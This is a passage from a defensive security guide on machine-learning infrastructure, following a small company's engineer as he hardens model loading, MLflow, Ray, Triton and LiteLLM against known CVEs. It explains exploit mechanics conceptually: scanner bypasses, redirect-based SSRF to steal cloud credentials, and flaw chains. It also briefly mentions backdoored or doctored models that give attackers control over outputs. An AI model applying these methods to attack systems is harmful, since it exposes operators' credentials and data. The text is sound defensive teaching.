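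Dana built Brackwater's arrival-time model with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and can save them as JSON without executable code. Unlike Keras, XGBoost has a fixed model structure, so its JSON doesn't need to name outside functions. The file omits some training settings, and XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle for preserving them. Dana's pipeline trains a new model every night with settings from its own code, so she can switch to JSON without losing them. If the model server accepts only that format, an intruder who replaces the champion model can still ruin the predictions but can no longer use the file to run code.

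Teams that use scikit-learn can convert some models to ONNX, which describes a model with a limited set of predefined operations. Scikit-learn's documentation calls ONNX the most secure option but recommends it only for making predictions, and many scikit-learn models have no converter. Kellas and colleagues add that attackers could abuse some ONNX operations in some circumstances, although nobody has observed a real attack. TensorFlow's SavedModel format deserves more caution because its developers describe it as insecure for untrusted models.

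### Restricted loaders

If a model is available only as pickle, PyTorch's weights_only setting can limit the damage. It reads the pickle instructions but allows only functions from a short approved list. It has been the default since PyTorch 2.6.

Kellas and colleagues compared it with two scanners and with PickleBall, their own tool. PickleBall analyses the source code of a machine-learning library to work out which functions its models need, and blocks everything else. The researchers tested all four on 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models.

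| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed | Harmless models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for forbidden functions in the file | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches for forbidden actions | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 |
| weights_only | Allows a fixed list of PyTorch functions | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Allows a list made for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

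Both restricted loaders stopped every malicious model, but weights_only also rejected more than a third of the harmless ones. Most teams would see a lower rejection rate, because all 95 harmless models it rejected came from four of the sixteen libraries tested: flair for text, PyAnnote for audio, and two libraries for recognising objects in images. Owen can quickly check whether Dana's preferred library is one of these four. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15.4% had a model that weights_only would reject.

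The rejections have led some library developers to turn the protection off. Flair's loading function does this automatically, so a user who never changes a PyTorch setting still loads the model without restrictions. Owen has to check for this in the libraries Dana uses as well as in her own code.

The test is also weak evidence of how well a restricted loader resists attackers who set out to defeat it. Other researchers' scanners had already found 82 of the 84 malicious models on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two to fool scanners. Because of such gaps and the 2025 PyTorch flaw, Owen uses weights_only together with an isolated machine.

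### Why scanners miss malicious models

A scanner usually inspects a model without loading it and flags the file if it refers to a function on a list of dangerous ones. Scanning takes few resources and can cover far more models than people could review. By April 2025, Protect AI, a company that scans Hugging Face's models, had checked 4.47 million model versions. Hugging Face also uses Picklescan, the most popular open-source scanner, for pickle files.

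A list of forbidden functions can never be complete, because Python has a vast number of functions and every new package adds more. GCVE's *CVE-2025-1716* reports that Picklescan's list left out pip, Python's package installer, so a model could install a malicious package while loading and still pass the scan. The maintainer could add pip to the list, but this would not block other dangerous functions missing from it.

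A scanner can also read a file differently from the program that later loads it. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* reports the pip problem and three others, in which misleading file names or altered archive details hid malicious content from the scanner. Picklescan's maintainers had fixed all four by version 0.0.23.

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three further flaws in Picklescan, each with a CVSS score of 9.3. In the first, Picklescan relied on a misleading file extension and returned an error, whereas PyTorch identified the file by its contents and loaded it. In the second, Picklescan stopped with an error at a damaged archive that PyTorch would still open. In the third, it labeled a dangerous file as merely suspicious. Picklescan 0.0.31 fixed all three in September 2025, three months before JFrog published the details. Even before the update, anyone who treated errors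 and "suspicious" labels as failures would have caught all three. JFrog likewise recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason.

Detection rates depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports a test on 3,000 malicious models designed to evade scanners. Picklescan and ModelScan detected none of them. Fickling, a stricter scanner, detected all of them but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 apparently harmless models.

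JFrog, which sells its own scanner, still prefers a well-maintained list of forbidden functions to a list of allowed ones. It argues that strict lists delay projects and encourage developers to disable them. Flair shows that this worry is justified. But at Brackwater, a wrongly rejected model takes up an hour or two of Dana's time, while a malicious one could expose every credential on her server. Brackwater also admits only a few outside models a year, so a list of allowed functions makes sense there. A company that takes in hundreds a day might find such a list much harder to sustain.

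The labels on Hugging Face can also be misleading. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test files for the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the CVEs became public. The site labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format, and it labeled two Keras models "Unsafe" even though their Lambda layers did nothing. Owen can use an "Unsafe" label as a reason to stop and investigate, but a "Safe" label may only mean that no scanner could read the file.

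### Converting a model or refusing it

If Dana's adapter had been available only as a pickle file, Owen could have converted it on a temporary machine with no credentials and no network connection. He would copy the file in, load it with `weights_only=True`, save the weights as safetensors, copy out only the new file and delete the machine. If loading the file ran malicious code, that code would have access to nothing valuable and no way to send data out.

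A malicious program on the temporary machine could still write anything into the new file, including a pickle with a false extension. Brackwater's other machines must therefore open the file only with a safetensors loader and reject it if that fails. Conversion also breaks some models, because they depend on custom objects that safetensors can't store. While both versions are still on the isolated machine, Dana should run the original and the converted model on the same test emails and compare the results.

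Conversion removes code but doesn't change what the model has learned. If somebody has trained the adapter to misfile complaints that contain a certain phrase, the safetensors version will misfile them too. Dana has to look for that kind of problem by testing the model's behaviour.

Owen could also refuse the adapter. This takes no work and avoids any risk from the file, but it can rule out useful models, since about a fifth of the popular repositories in the Kellas study offered only pickle files. Dana can choose among many models for sorting emails, so she loses little by refusing one. A team that needed PyAnnote for its audio recordings might have no good substitute and would have more reason to set up an isolated machine.

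### Brackwater's admission rule

Owen doesn't count popularity in a model's favour. Pluto Security describes a Hugging Face repository that contained a program for stealing passwords and keys, yet reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Owen writes a rule that he or Dana can apply to each download, then tries it on the email sorter's two parts, the base model and the adapter. The base model passes. The adapter's repository contains a safetensors file and a pickle file of training settings, so he copies only the safetensors file.

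1. **Identify every part.** Record the uploader, repository and exact version of each model, adapter and dataset. A signature can confirm who published a file, but not that the file is harmless.
2. **Copy only data.** Accept safetensors or GGUF weights, XGBoost JSON, and datasets that need no loading script. Treat pickle, Keras, Skops and SavedModel files as programs. Accept ONNX only for making predictions.
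3. **Refuse hidden requirements.** Reject anything that needs trust_remote_code, a loading script, weights_only switched off or an extra package, unless somebody has reviewed that code as they would any other outside program.
4. **Convert or refuse pickle.** Convert it on an isolated machine, and if the conversion fails, refuse the model.
5. **Scan every file.** Stop if the scanner reports a danger, a suspicion or an error. A clean result doesn't override any other step.
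6. **Load it in isolation first.** Use a machine with no credentials or outgoing connection, and with updated software, including Transformers 5.3.0 or later. Admit the model to the registry only after it has passed Dana's tests there.

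## Checking platform servers for exploitable flaws

The admission rule covers the files that Owen and Dana choose to bring in, but Brackwater's servers also accept requests from anyone who can connect to them. A badly handled request can expose a key or run a stranger's program. Owen doesn't have time to read the source code of every tool he runs, but he can read each tool's API documentation, which lists the requests other programs can send to it, and look for the kinds an attacker could misuse.

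| Question | Where Owen looks | What would worry him |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new installation require a login? | The installation guide, then the server itself from a laptop with no account | The login is an optional extra, or some requests skip it |
| Which requests run code? | Jobs, pipelines, model uploads, custom functions | Somebody without an account can send them |
| Which requests make the server contact another address? | Notifications, model downloads, addresses of model providers | The sender chooses the address and sees the reply |
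| Which requests read or write files? | Artifact uploads and downloads, locations of registered models | The sender chooses the location |
| Does the server accept serialized objects from other machines? | Connections between the machines of a cluster | It unpickles whatever arrives |

A serialized object is one that a program has turned into bytes so that another program can rebuild it, as pickle does with models.

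Many of the answers will be yes, which isn't a problem in itself, because Dana needs the platform to run her code. Owen is looking for requests that someone without an account can send, or that let a user act with access they weren't given. He goes through the table once without an account and once with the least privileged account he can create, because some flaws can be exploited with only that level of access. He begins with MLflow, which he already knows is open to the whole office.

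### How a webhook test reached inside the network

A webhook is an address that a server contacts automatically when something happens. Owen set one up in MLflow so that a message appears in the company chat whenever Dana registers a new model version. MLflow can also send a test message so he can check whether the address works.

This feature lets a user choose where the server sends a request. MLflow often runs inside a private network, where it can reach machines that the user can't. An attack that makes a server contact such a machine is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

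MLflow originally accepted any webhook address. OSV's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-2393, which let a logged-in attacker point a webhook at an internal service and make MLflow send requests to it. MLflow's developers responded by adding a check, described in MLflow's *Webhooks*, that accepts only HTTPS addresses and rejects any hostname that resolves to a private or reserved network address. The check runs when somebody saves a webhook and again when MLflow sends a request.

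Both times, though, the guard examined only the address in the webhook's settings. The result was a second flaw, CVE-2026-64849. Endor Labs' *MLflow*, which reprints the maintainers' advisory, gives the sequence:

1. An attacker who can connect to the server creates a webhook with the address of a public website they control. Unless the owner has turned on authentication, MLflow asks for no login.
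2. MLflow looks up the website's name, finds a public address and accepts the webhook.
3. The attacker asks MLflow to test the webhook. MLflow checks the same address again and sends its request.
4. The website answers with a redirect, a standard reply that sends a visitor to another address. This one leads into the private network, and MLflow follows it without checking the new address.
5. MLflow shows the attacker the full reply from the internal machine.

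The attacker could also use domain name system (DNS) rebinding instead of a redirect. MLflow looked up the network address for the website's name once to check it and again to connect, and the name's owner could change the address between the two lookups. The advisory describes the redirect as the reliable method.

In many server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaws, the attacker can make the server send a request but can't see the response, which limits what they can steal. MLflow's webhook test feature returned the response because legitimate users need it to find out why a webhook isn't working. An attacker could also send instructions to internal management services, some of which shut down programs on request, by using a type of redirect that preserves the original message.

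### Why the stolen reply contains credentials

An attacker who can read replies from inside a network will usually try the cloud metadata service first. A rented machine often needs credentials, for example to read from an object store. If the machine has a role and no permanent key, programs on it can get temporary credentials with the role's permissions from the metadata service. The service answers at a fixed address, 169.254.169.254, which only the machine itself can reach.

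In its simplest form, the service requires no password, because only programs on the machine can call it and the owner presumably chose those programs. An attacker can use SSRF to get around this by making MLflow send the request. Because the request comes from the machine, the service returns the credentials, and MLflow passes them to the attacker. The attacker can then use the credentials from their own computer until they expire, without accessing MLflow again. If the owner gave the role more access than MLflow needs, the attacker gets that extra access too.

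Hive Pro's *MLflow SSRF Flaw (CVE-2026-64849) Hands Attackers Your Cloud Credentials* lists AWS, Azure and Google Cloud as exposed in this way, which is probably too broad. Azure and Google refuse metadata requests that lack a special header, and a redirecting website has no obvious way to make MLflow add one. The newer version of AWS's metadata service requires callers to obtain a session token first, but owners can leave the older version on, and it answers plain requests. If Brackwater's machines run on AWS, Owen should require the newer version on all of them. This would make the cloud credentials much harder to steal, though it wouldn't fix the flaw in MLflow.

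Attackers have tried to steal cloud credentials through the MLflow flaw that CISA added to its KEV catalog on 19 August. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* cites watchTowr, a company that looks for its customers' exposed systems. watchTowr reported attacks on cloud-hosted servers within hours of the CVE's assignment. Neither company said how many victims there were.

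### Which MLflow version fixed what

The sources give different versions for the fix to the earlier flaw, and a company that relied on the wrong one could have stayed exposed. OSV lists 3.9.0, but the maintainers' later advisory lists 3.10.0 as the first version with the guard and identifies the code change that added it. The advisory is probably right, because the maintainers had to trace the guard's history to explain how it failed. It is safest to assume that 3.9.0 has no guard.

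MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official CVE record for the later flaw, lists every version before 3.15.0 as affected. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, starts the range at 3.3.0, presumably because earlier versions had no webhooks. The difference hardly matters in practice, since older versions of MLflow have other serious flaws.

| MLflow version | What it checks before sending a webhook request | What an attacker can still reach |
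|---|---|---|
| 3.3.0 to 3.8 | Nothing | Any internal address |
| 3.9 | Nothing, if the maintainers' date is right | Any internal address |
| 3.10.0 to 3.14 | The address in the webhook's settings | Any internal address, through a redirect or a changed name lookup |
| 3.15.0 | The address of each connection it actually opens | Some internal addresses written in IPv6 form |
| 3.16.0 | The same, after decoding IPv6 forms | Nothing by the routes in the advisory |

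MLflow 3.15.0 checks the actual network address of each connection just after opening it and before sending any data. It also checks redirects, because each one opens a new connection. Changing the address that a name resolves to makes no difference, because MLflow no longer relies on the name.

The new check still missed some addresses because IPv6, the newer system of network addresses, has ways of writing an older IPv4 address inside a longer one, and the check didn't decode all of them. Four separate reports led to the changes in version 3.16.0, which the advisory recommends for anyone on an IPv6 network. Owen may as well install it even if he isn't on one.

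Creating a webhook with an internal address wouldn't show Owen whether the guard can be bypassed, because MLflow would refuse the address even on a vulnerable version. The researcher who reported CVE-2026-64849 ran that test on 3.13.0 and got an error, then got through with a redirect. Owen learns more from the version number, and his server runs 3.13.0, the same version.

The severity scores are a poor guide here too. The later flaw scores 9.3, and the ratings OSV lists for the earlier one work out to 7.1, yet the earlier flaw was easier to exploit because the attacker didn't need a website or a redirect. Both flaws are rated "high" for potential loss of secrets. The scores differ because the assessors of the earlier flaw assumed that the attacker needed an account, while those of the later flaw counted damage to systems beyond MLflow. On a server with no login, an attacker could exploit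 either flaw without an account.

### What a login would have stopped

Rapid7 points out that CVE-2026-64849 doesn't bypass MLflow's own authentication. Once an owner turns authentication on, only administrators can create or test a webhook, so Owen could have kept strangers out of this feature without installing an update.

The advisory is correct that a default MLflow server starts without a login. But by default the server accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so a newly installed one is not open to the internet. Its owner has to open it, and the documentation recommends adding a login at that point, through a proxy (an intermediate server that checks each visitor) or a virtual private network. Owen opened Brackwater's server so that Dana could use it from her desk, but he forgot to add the login he had planned to add later.

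An MLflow server that accepts connections only from its own machine can still be attacked. OSV's *CVE-2025-14279* (2026) describes how a malicious website could use DNS rebinding against MLflow up to version 3.4.0. If a user opened such a site while running MLflow on their laptop, the site could make their browser send MLflow requests that read, changed or deleted their experiments. Versions from 3.5.0 on check the host name in each request and, by default, accept only the local machine's name and private network addresses.

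Requiring users to log in would not have prevented attacks through a third SSRF flaw, in MLflow's own AI gateway. A user who saves a provider's key in the gateway also enters the provider's address. Red Hat's *MLflow* (2026) reports under CVE-2026-71211 that MLflow never applied its webhook guard to this address. Any logged-in user, even one with a read-only account, could save an internal address, have the gateway contact it and read the full reply. Red Hat's entry, last changed on 27 August, rates the flaw as medium severity and names no fixed version. It also mentions a separate flaw in the same feature, CVE-2026-4035, that could send a secret from the server's environment variables to an address the user chose.

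Owen therefore has to check each feature separately for requests that make the server contact another address. Developers who have fixed a mistake in one place may have made the same mistake in another, and the release notes will mention only the place they fixed. Brackwater uses LiteLLM as its gateway, so he checks whether he can block MLflow's gateway at the proxy and finds that nobody needs it.

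### Files the server fetches on a user's behalf

Updates have fixed the flaws in how MLflow handled file requests in 2023, but server features that work as designed can still give users more access than Owen intended.

Under the default arrangement, the tracking server uses its own credentials to fetch and save files in the object store, so users don't need any. This keeps storage keys off Dana's laptop, but the MLflow project warns that it also lets users reach every artifact the server can reach. Brackwater's server has no login and its key can write to the object store, so anyone in the office could have used the server to access the model files.

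Owen's second finding is that MLflow, by default, doesn't check the file location someone gives when registering a new model version. An intruder could therefore register a version whose files sit in storage the intruder controls. If a script then gave that version the "champion" alias, Brackwater's model server would fetch the intruder's files.

MLflow has a setting that restricts a model version's location to a pattern, and Owen sets it to allow only MLflow's own artifact store. The pattern needs a start-of-text marker, because otherwise MLflow accepts any location that contains the approved text, even at the end of an attacker's address. MLflow applies the setting only when somebody registers a version, so Owen checks the versions already in the registry by hand.

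### Langflow and requests that run code

If a server runs code for its users, one mistake in its login checks can allow remote code execution. Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI applications by joining components on a screen, and some of those components can contain Python written by the user. On 1 September, Arghire (2026) reported in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* that attackers had begun using CVE-2026-0768, which lets someone without an account run Python on the server.

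Brackwater doesn't use Langflow, but Owen would have treated it as he now treats MLflow. A proxy that requires a login before passing on any request would have stopped strangers from reaching the faulty code, even if no update existed. It also keeps strangers from reaching flaws nobody has found yet, but it doesn't stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen account.

Built-in authentication is reliable only while someone maintains the software. TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models, rejects requests without a valid token by default, which is a safer default than MLflow's. But PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* carries a notice that the project will receive no more security patches. If a researcher finds a way to bypass the token check, every TorchServe user will have a flaw that no update will fix. Owen therefore adds the date of each tool's latest release to his notes.

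### Ray and the ShadowRay campaigns

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a computation across a cluster of machines. Users send it jobs, which can be any program. For years Ray had no login of its own, so anyone who could connect to its dashboard could submit a job and run code on the cluster. Researchers reported this as CVE-2023-48022, and Ray's maintainers disputed that it was a vulnerability.

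Attacks began before the dispute ended. Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, revealed the first campaign in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, records that the intruders stole computing power and exposed sensitive data. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo found in early November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024.

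The attackers in the second campaign mostly used Ray's normal features. They found open dashboards by sending out jobs that only reported back, and each report showed them a server they could target. They then submitted more jobs and read Ray's error messages to find out why some had failed. Ray's scheduler let them start a program on every machine in a cluster, so they could spread without exploiting another flaw. Some of the programs mined cryptocurrency, and others searched for cloud credentials or gave the attackers a command line, which in one case stayed open for 22 hours.

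An owner watching Ray's dashboard could easily have missed the attack. The attackers limited themselves to about 60% of the processors to avoid slowing the machines severely. On one cluster, the dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while a mining program was using almost 24 gigabytes of their memory. After Oligo's report, GitLab removed the account the attackers used to distribute their programs, but they were back on GitHub within five days.

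Lumelsky and Elbaz write that a few thousand Ray servers were exposed to the internet at the time of the first campaign, but also that attackers had compromised thousands, so it isn't clear what share of the exposed servers escaped. For November 2025, they give more than 200,000 exposed servers in one place and more than 230,000 in another. Both figures count servers that answered a scan, including some honeypots, and the researchers don't state how many they confirmed as vulnerable or compromised. The larger figure is therefore an upper limit on the number of victims in the second campaign, and nobody has published an actual count.

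Many more people had exposed Ray to the internet after a widely reported attack than before it. Some of the increase must come from Ray's growing popularity, but the warnings clearly didn't reach everybody.

### Whether a missing login is a flaw

In *Security*, Ray's maintainers make a serious argument that security "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster", which means a controlled network and a separate cluster for any work that needs isolation. They explain that Ray exists to run arbitrary code and can't distinguish a training experiment from a break-in tool. It also doesn't separate users' jobs on the same cluster or give developers different permissions. On this view, anyone who puts a Ray dashboard on the internet is misusing Ray, and issuing a CVE puts the blame on the wrong party. Adding a login might even make things worse if owners took it as a reason to drop the network controls.

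JFrog called this an unreasonable requirement for server software, because very few of the people who install it can guarantee such a network. A company like Brackwater has one office network, with laptops, printers and visitors' phones on it. Owen could build a separate network for Ray, but he would first have to know Ray needs one, and he might learn that only from a security page he had no reason to open.

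JFrog has the stronger argument about defaults. Most victims of ShadowRay were exposed because strangers could submit jobs, which even a basic login would have prevented. The number of exposed servers suggests that a warning in the manual was not enough. The maintainers are partly addressing a different question, and they are right that a login can't make Ray safe to share with untrusted people, because anyone who logs in can run any code.

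Ray's developers have since moved a long way towards that position. Ray has offered token login since version 2.52.0, and version 2.59 turns it on by default for clusters on a single machine. But if somebody starts a cluster's main machine by hand before a token exists, version 2.59 starts the cluster without a login and only prints a warning, which the owner could miss. Under Ray's stated rules for version 2.61 onwards, every cluster requires a token unless the owner deliberately switches the login off, so starting the main machine this way fails until the owner creates one.

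The token's limits follow from the maintainers' view of security. Everyone on the cluster shares one token, so Ray can't tell users apart, and the owner can't revoke one person's access without replacing the token for everyone. The token never expires. Ray stores it in a plain-text file and sends it over the network unencrypted unless the owner adds encryption. Anyscale, which develops Ray, also exempts some communication between programs on the same machine from token authentication. According to the documentation, owners should still keep the cluster on a controlled network, with the token as an additional layer of protection.

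If Brackwater adopted Ray, Owen would check the setting as well as the version. He would also plan the move to 2.61, because any machine or program without the token will lose its connection to the cluster, and a hurried engineer might restore the connection by switching the login off.

### Objects sent between machines

Ray's documentation describes a third way to run code on a cluster, besides submitting a job and calling the dashboard. Machines in a cluster send one another Python objects, which Ray converts to bytes with cloudpickle, an extended version of pickle. Rebuilding an object from those bytes can run malicious code on the receiving machine, just as loading a pickle model can. An attacker who can connect to the right port, a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections, can send the bytes directly, without persuading anyone to download a file.

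The same danger existed in several inference servers, also called model servers. Oligo's researchers described it in November 2025 and called it ShadowMQ because the servers used ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. ZeroMQ's Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. This is reasonable between two parts of one program on one machine, but some inference servers used the function on connections that other machines could reach, without first checking who had sent the message.

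Oligo's researchers had found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and Meta fixed it by replacing pickle with JSON. The researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from one project to another, and a comment in SGLang's file credited vLLM as the source. Because Meta's fix changed only its own code, each of the other projects needed a separate fix, and some still lacked a complete one when Oligo published its findings.

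A scanner that matches product names against CVEs could not have warned users of a product with copied flawed code until somebody examined that product. Owen can do better by listing the ports on which each server accepts connections, then checking the documentation or source code for any that use pickle, cloudpickle or ZeroMQ's unpickling function. He limits access to those ports to the machines that need it. A small company has a rare advantage here, because Brackwater's arrival-time model fits on a single machine and its server has no reason to accept objects from any other.

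Owen spends the rest of the afternoon on MLflow. He installs 3.16.0, puts a login in front of the server and gives Dana an ordinary account. Then he borrows the office laptop again, and this time he needs a password to open the model registry.

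## Working out how flaws combine into a full attack

MLflow is now updated and has a login, but Owen still has a page of weaknesses from his inventory and only a few hours a week to fix them. He can't rely on severity scores alone to decide what to fix first, because an attack chain can consist entirely of flaws with modest scores, and some of his worst entries, such as a storage key that grants too much access, have no score.

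He therefore rewrites each weakness as two short phrases, the access an attacker needs before using it and the access they gain from it. Wherever one weakness gives the access that another requires, he draws an arrow from the first to the second. Any path of arrows from "stranger on the internet" to something Brackwater can't risk losing is an attack chain. Once he has all the paths, he looks for the step whose removal breaks the most of them.

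### A settings file that takes over a notebook server

The shortest chain worth drawing has two steps and begins with an MLflow recipe, a plain-text settings file for a standard training job. A recipe contains no program, so Dana would have little reason to distrust one from a stranger. But MLflow up to version 2.9.2 copied text from the recipe into the results it displayed without first removing any scripts. JFrog's advisory *JFSA-2024-000631930* (2024) classifies this flaw (CVE-2024-27132) as cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker puts a script into a page that somebody else opens.

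On Owen's map, the attacker first needs Dana to run their recipe, which puts a script in her notebook page. Scripts in Jupyter's output can run code on the server, so in the second step the attacker needs only that script to take control of the notebook server. JFrog demonstrated this with a script that added a new block to the notebook, filled it with Python and ran it. The attacker doesn't have to write the recipe, because they could alter a trustworthy one on its way to Dana over an insecure network.

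The published scores for this flaw differ. GitLab lists 7.5, while vuln.today's *Mlflow CVE-2024-27132* (2024) shows a 9.6 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. One reason is that the lower score is based on the attack being difficult and the higher one on it being easy. Neither score depends on whether a particular company opens recipes in Jupyter, which Owen knows but the people who assigned the scores did not. JFrog recommends treating every XSS flaw in a machine-learning library as possible code execution, because data scientists often use these libraries in notebooks.

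Owen can break the chain at either step. MLflow 2.10.0 fixes the flaw used in the first step, but that flaw is in the client library on Dana's notebook server, so updating the tracking server didn't fix it. JFrog's extension for isolating notebook output is meant to break the second step. It is more useful to him because it also covers XSS flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Chains through the registry and the model server

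JFrog's 2024 research also laid out two longer chains. One starts outside the company and spreads through a model registry such as MLflow:

1. The attacker uploads an attractive model with hidden code to a public site such as Hugging Face.
2. A data scientist loads the model, and the code runs inside the company.
3. The attacker gets into the model registry because it has no login, because the data scientist's machine holds credentials for it, or because it has an unpatched flaw.
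4. The attacker adds malicious code to every model in the registry.
5. Colleagues and servers fetch the latest versions as they always do, and the code runs on their machines too.

The third step has three alternatives, and an attacker needs only one. Owen has closed two of them with the login and the update. The remaining one is Dana's saved password on the notebook server. She needs a saved password to work, but Owen can limit what it allows. If her everyday account can only read registered models and a separate account is needed to change them, malicious code on her server gets no further than the third step. The fifth step also depends on a format, such as pickle, that can run code during loading.

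The other chain starts with an attacker who already has access to the company's network or cloud account. They upload a new model to the model server, which runs code hidden in the model when it loads the file. JFrog points out that adding a model almost always takes fewer privileges than changing an existing one, so a company that carefully guards its live models may still let many employees start this chain. The code first runs in a container. To control the whole server, the attacker must then break out through a known Linux flaw or weak separation between models. KServe and Seldon Core differ in how they separate models.

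An attacker who controls a model's answers can use them to gain further access. In JFrog's example, a developer asks a doctored language model which package to use for image recognition, and the model recommends one that gives the attacker remote access. Owen had listed "changes the model's answers" as the end of a path, but he now adds an arrow from it to anyone who acts on those answers.

### Brackwater's map

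Owen draws the paths that lead to Brackwater's model server, using the rows of his inventory.

| Weakness | Access needed | Access gained |
|---|---|---|
| A former contractor's token still works | The token | Code on the notebook server |
| Some outside models run code when loaded | A hostile model that Dana loads | Code on the notebook server |
| Jupyter runs scripts in displayed output | A script in a result that Dana opens | Code on the notebook server |
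| The notebook server's storage key allows writing | Code on the notebook server | Power to overwrite model files |
| Kubeflow runs whatever is in the code repository | A web developer's account | Code in the training pipeline |
| The pipeline's storage key allows writing | Code in the training pipeline | Power to overwrite model files |
| The model server loads whatever file it finds | Power to overwrite model files | False predictions, and code on the model server if it accepts pickle |

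An intruder has four attack paths, three through the notebook server and one through the pipeline. Cancelling the contractor's token breaks one path, and giving the notebook server a read-only storage key breaks all three that go through it. If the model server accepts only XGBoost's JSON files, an intruder can't use any of the four paths to run code there, but can still use all of them to produce false predictions. The pipeline has to save a new model every night, so Owen can't remove its write access.

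Owen starts with the read-only key because it takes ten minutes and blocks the most paths to false predictions. He then checks whether an intruder could gain the same access another way, and finds one. The notebook server also holds Dana's MLflow password, and MLflow's tracking server writes files to the object store on behalf of its users. An intruder who can no longer overwrite a model directly could still do so through MLflow. Owen adds a row for Dana's password and plans the separate registry account that JFrog's first chain had already suggested.

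A map like this leaves out anything missing from the inventory it was built from, as well as flaws that nobody has discovered. Owen can allow for undiscovered flaws by asking what an intruder would gain from taking over any one server.

### An error message from a Triton server

In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described an attack chain that starts with an error message in Triton Inference Server, NVIDIA's open-source model server. When someone sent an oversized request, the part of Triton that runs Python models returned an error containing the name of a private area of the machine's memory. The name reveals no customer data, so an engineer could reasonably give the bug low priority.

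Triton also lets clients pass data through shared memory. A client names a memory area it has set up, and Triton reads from it or writes to it. Triton didn't check that the area belonged to the client, so an attacker could supply the leaked name and then use ordinary requests to read and change the memory that Triton used to coordinate its own work. Wiz concluded that this could lead to full control of the server, but withheld the details of the last step. The attacker didn't need an account for any step.

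Wiz called these "seemingly minor flaws", and the scores partly support this. NKI's *CVE-2025-23334*, a page from Hungary's national cybersecurity institute, gives one of the chain's three CVEs a score of 5.9 and normal priority. But NVIDIA fixed all three in version 25.07, and Dataconomy (2025) reports that Wiz researcher Nir Ohfeld considered the update enough to block the whole attack chain. A company that installed it to fix any one flaw would also have fixed the other two, even without knowing they were connected.

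Wiz had reported the chain on 15 May, and the fix came on 4 August, so for almost three months owners could protect themselves only by limiting who could connect. Version 25.07 is no longer enough, because the UAE Cyber Security Council later warned of further flaws in Triton, including one in the same Python component with a severity score of 9.8, and recommended version 25.08.

### The LiteLLM gateway and a package beneath it

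Severity scores are less reliable when the flaws are in different products, as happened in 2026 with LiteLLM, the gateway that holds Brackwater's provider keys.

The LiteLLM gateway can connect models to outside tools. In versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6, its function for testing a new connection started whatever program the request named. Exploiting this flaw, CVE-2026-42271, appeared to require a valid gateway key, so an owner who trusted everyone with a key might have thought the fix could wait.

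LiteLLM depends on Starlette, a Python package for building web servers. Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710* explains that Starlette before version 1.0.1 rebuilt the address of each request using a header that the sender controls, without checking it first. A malformed header could make a security check use one address while the server acted on another. Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* reports that the company's researchers used this flaw to get past LiteLLM's login. Anyone who could connect to a vulnerable gateway could then run programs on it.

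Horizon3.ai scored the combination at 10.0, the maximum. GitLab lists the Starlette flaw alone at 6.5, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48710* rates it moderate. The 6.5 is defensible because the flaw does little harm in a program that doesn't use the rebuilt address for security. But according to Penligent, X41 D-Sec, the security firm that discovered the flaw, rated it high. X41 found it while auditing vLLM, a widely used model server, where it might matter more.

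Owen's map shows at once how the two flaws fit together, because one gets an attacker past the login and the other requires that access. He would have missed the danger if he had worked down a list of scores, where a 6.5 in an unfamiliar package would have been near the bottom. Waiting for evidence of attacks would also have been slow. According to Penligent, CISA added the Starlette flaw to the KEV catalog on 2 September, more than three months after its disclosure in May.

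LiteLLM 1.83.7 and Starlette 1.0.1 contain the fixes. Either update breaks this chain, but Owen needs both. With only the Starlette update, someone who stole the customer-service application's virtual key could still run programs on the gateway. With only the LiteLLM update, the login bypass might still work against other functions or other servers built on Starlette.

#### A flaw in the login check itself

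Some of the same LiteLLM versions also had a flaw that would have ranked high on a list sorted by score. Dholakia and Jaffer explain in *Security Update* that in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, someone without an account could send a request that reached the database through the code that checks keys. This was an SQL injection, in which text from a request becomes part of a database command. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reports a score of 9.3 for the flaw, CVE-2026-42208. Attackers began using it within 36 hours of its disclosure in April, according to The Hacker News.

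LiteLLM 1.83.7 also fixes this flaw, and Dholakia and Jaffer, who run the company behind LiteLLM, recommend 1.83.10 or later. But updating doesn't protect a database that has already been copied. If the thief later finds another way to run a program on the gateway, they can take the encryption key and decrypt the provider keys in the copy. Only replacing the provider keys makes the copy mostly useless, so Owen would have to replace them even if he found no sign that anyone had used them.

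#### From an ordinary account to a developer's laptop

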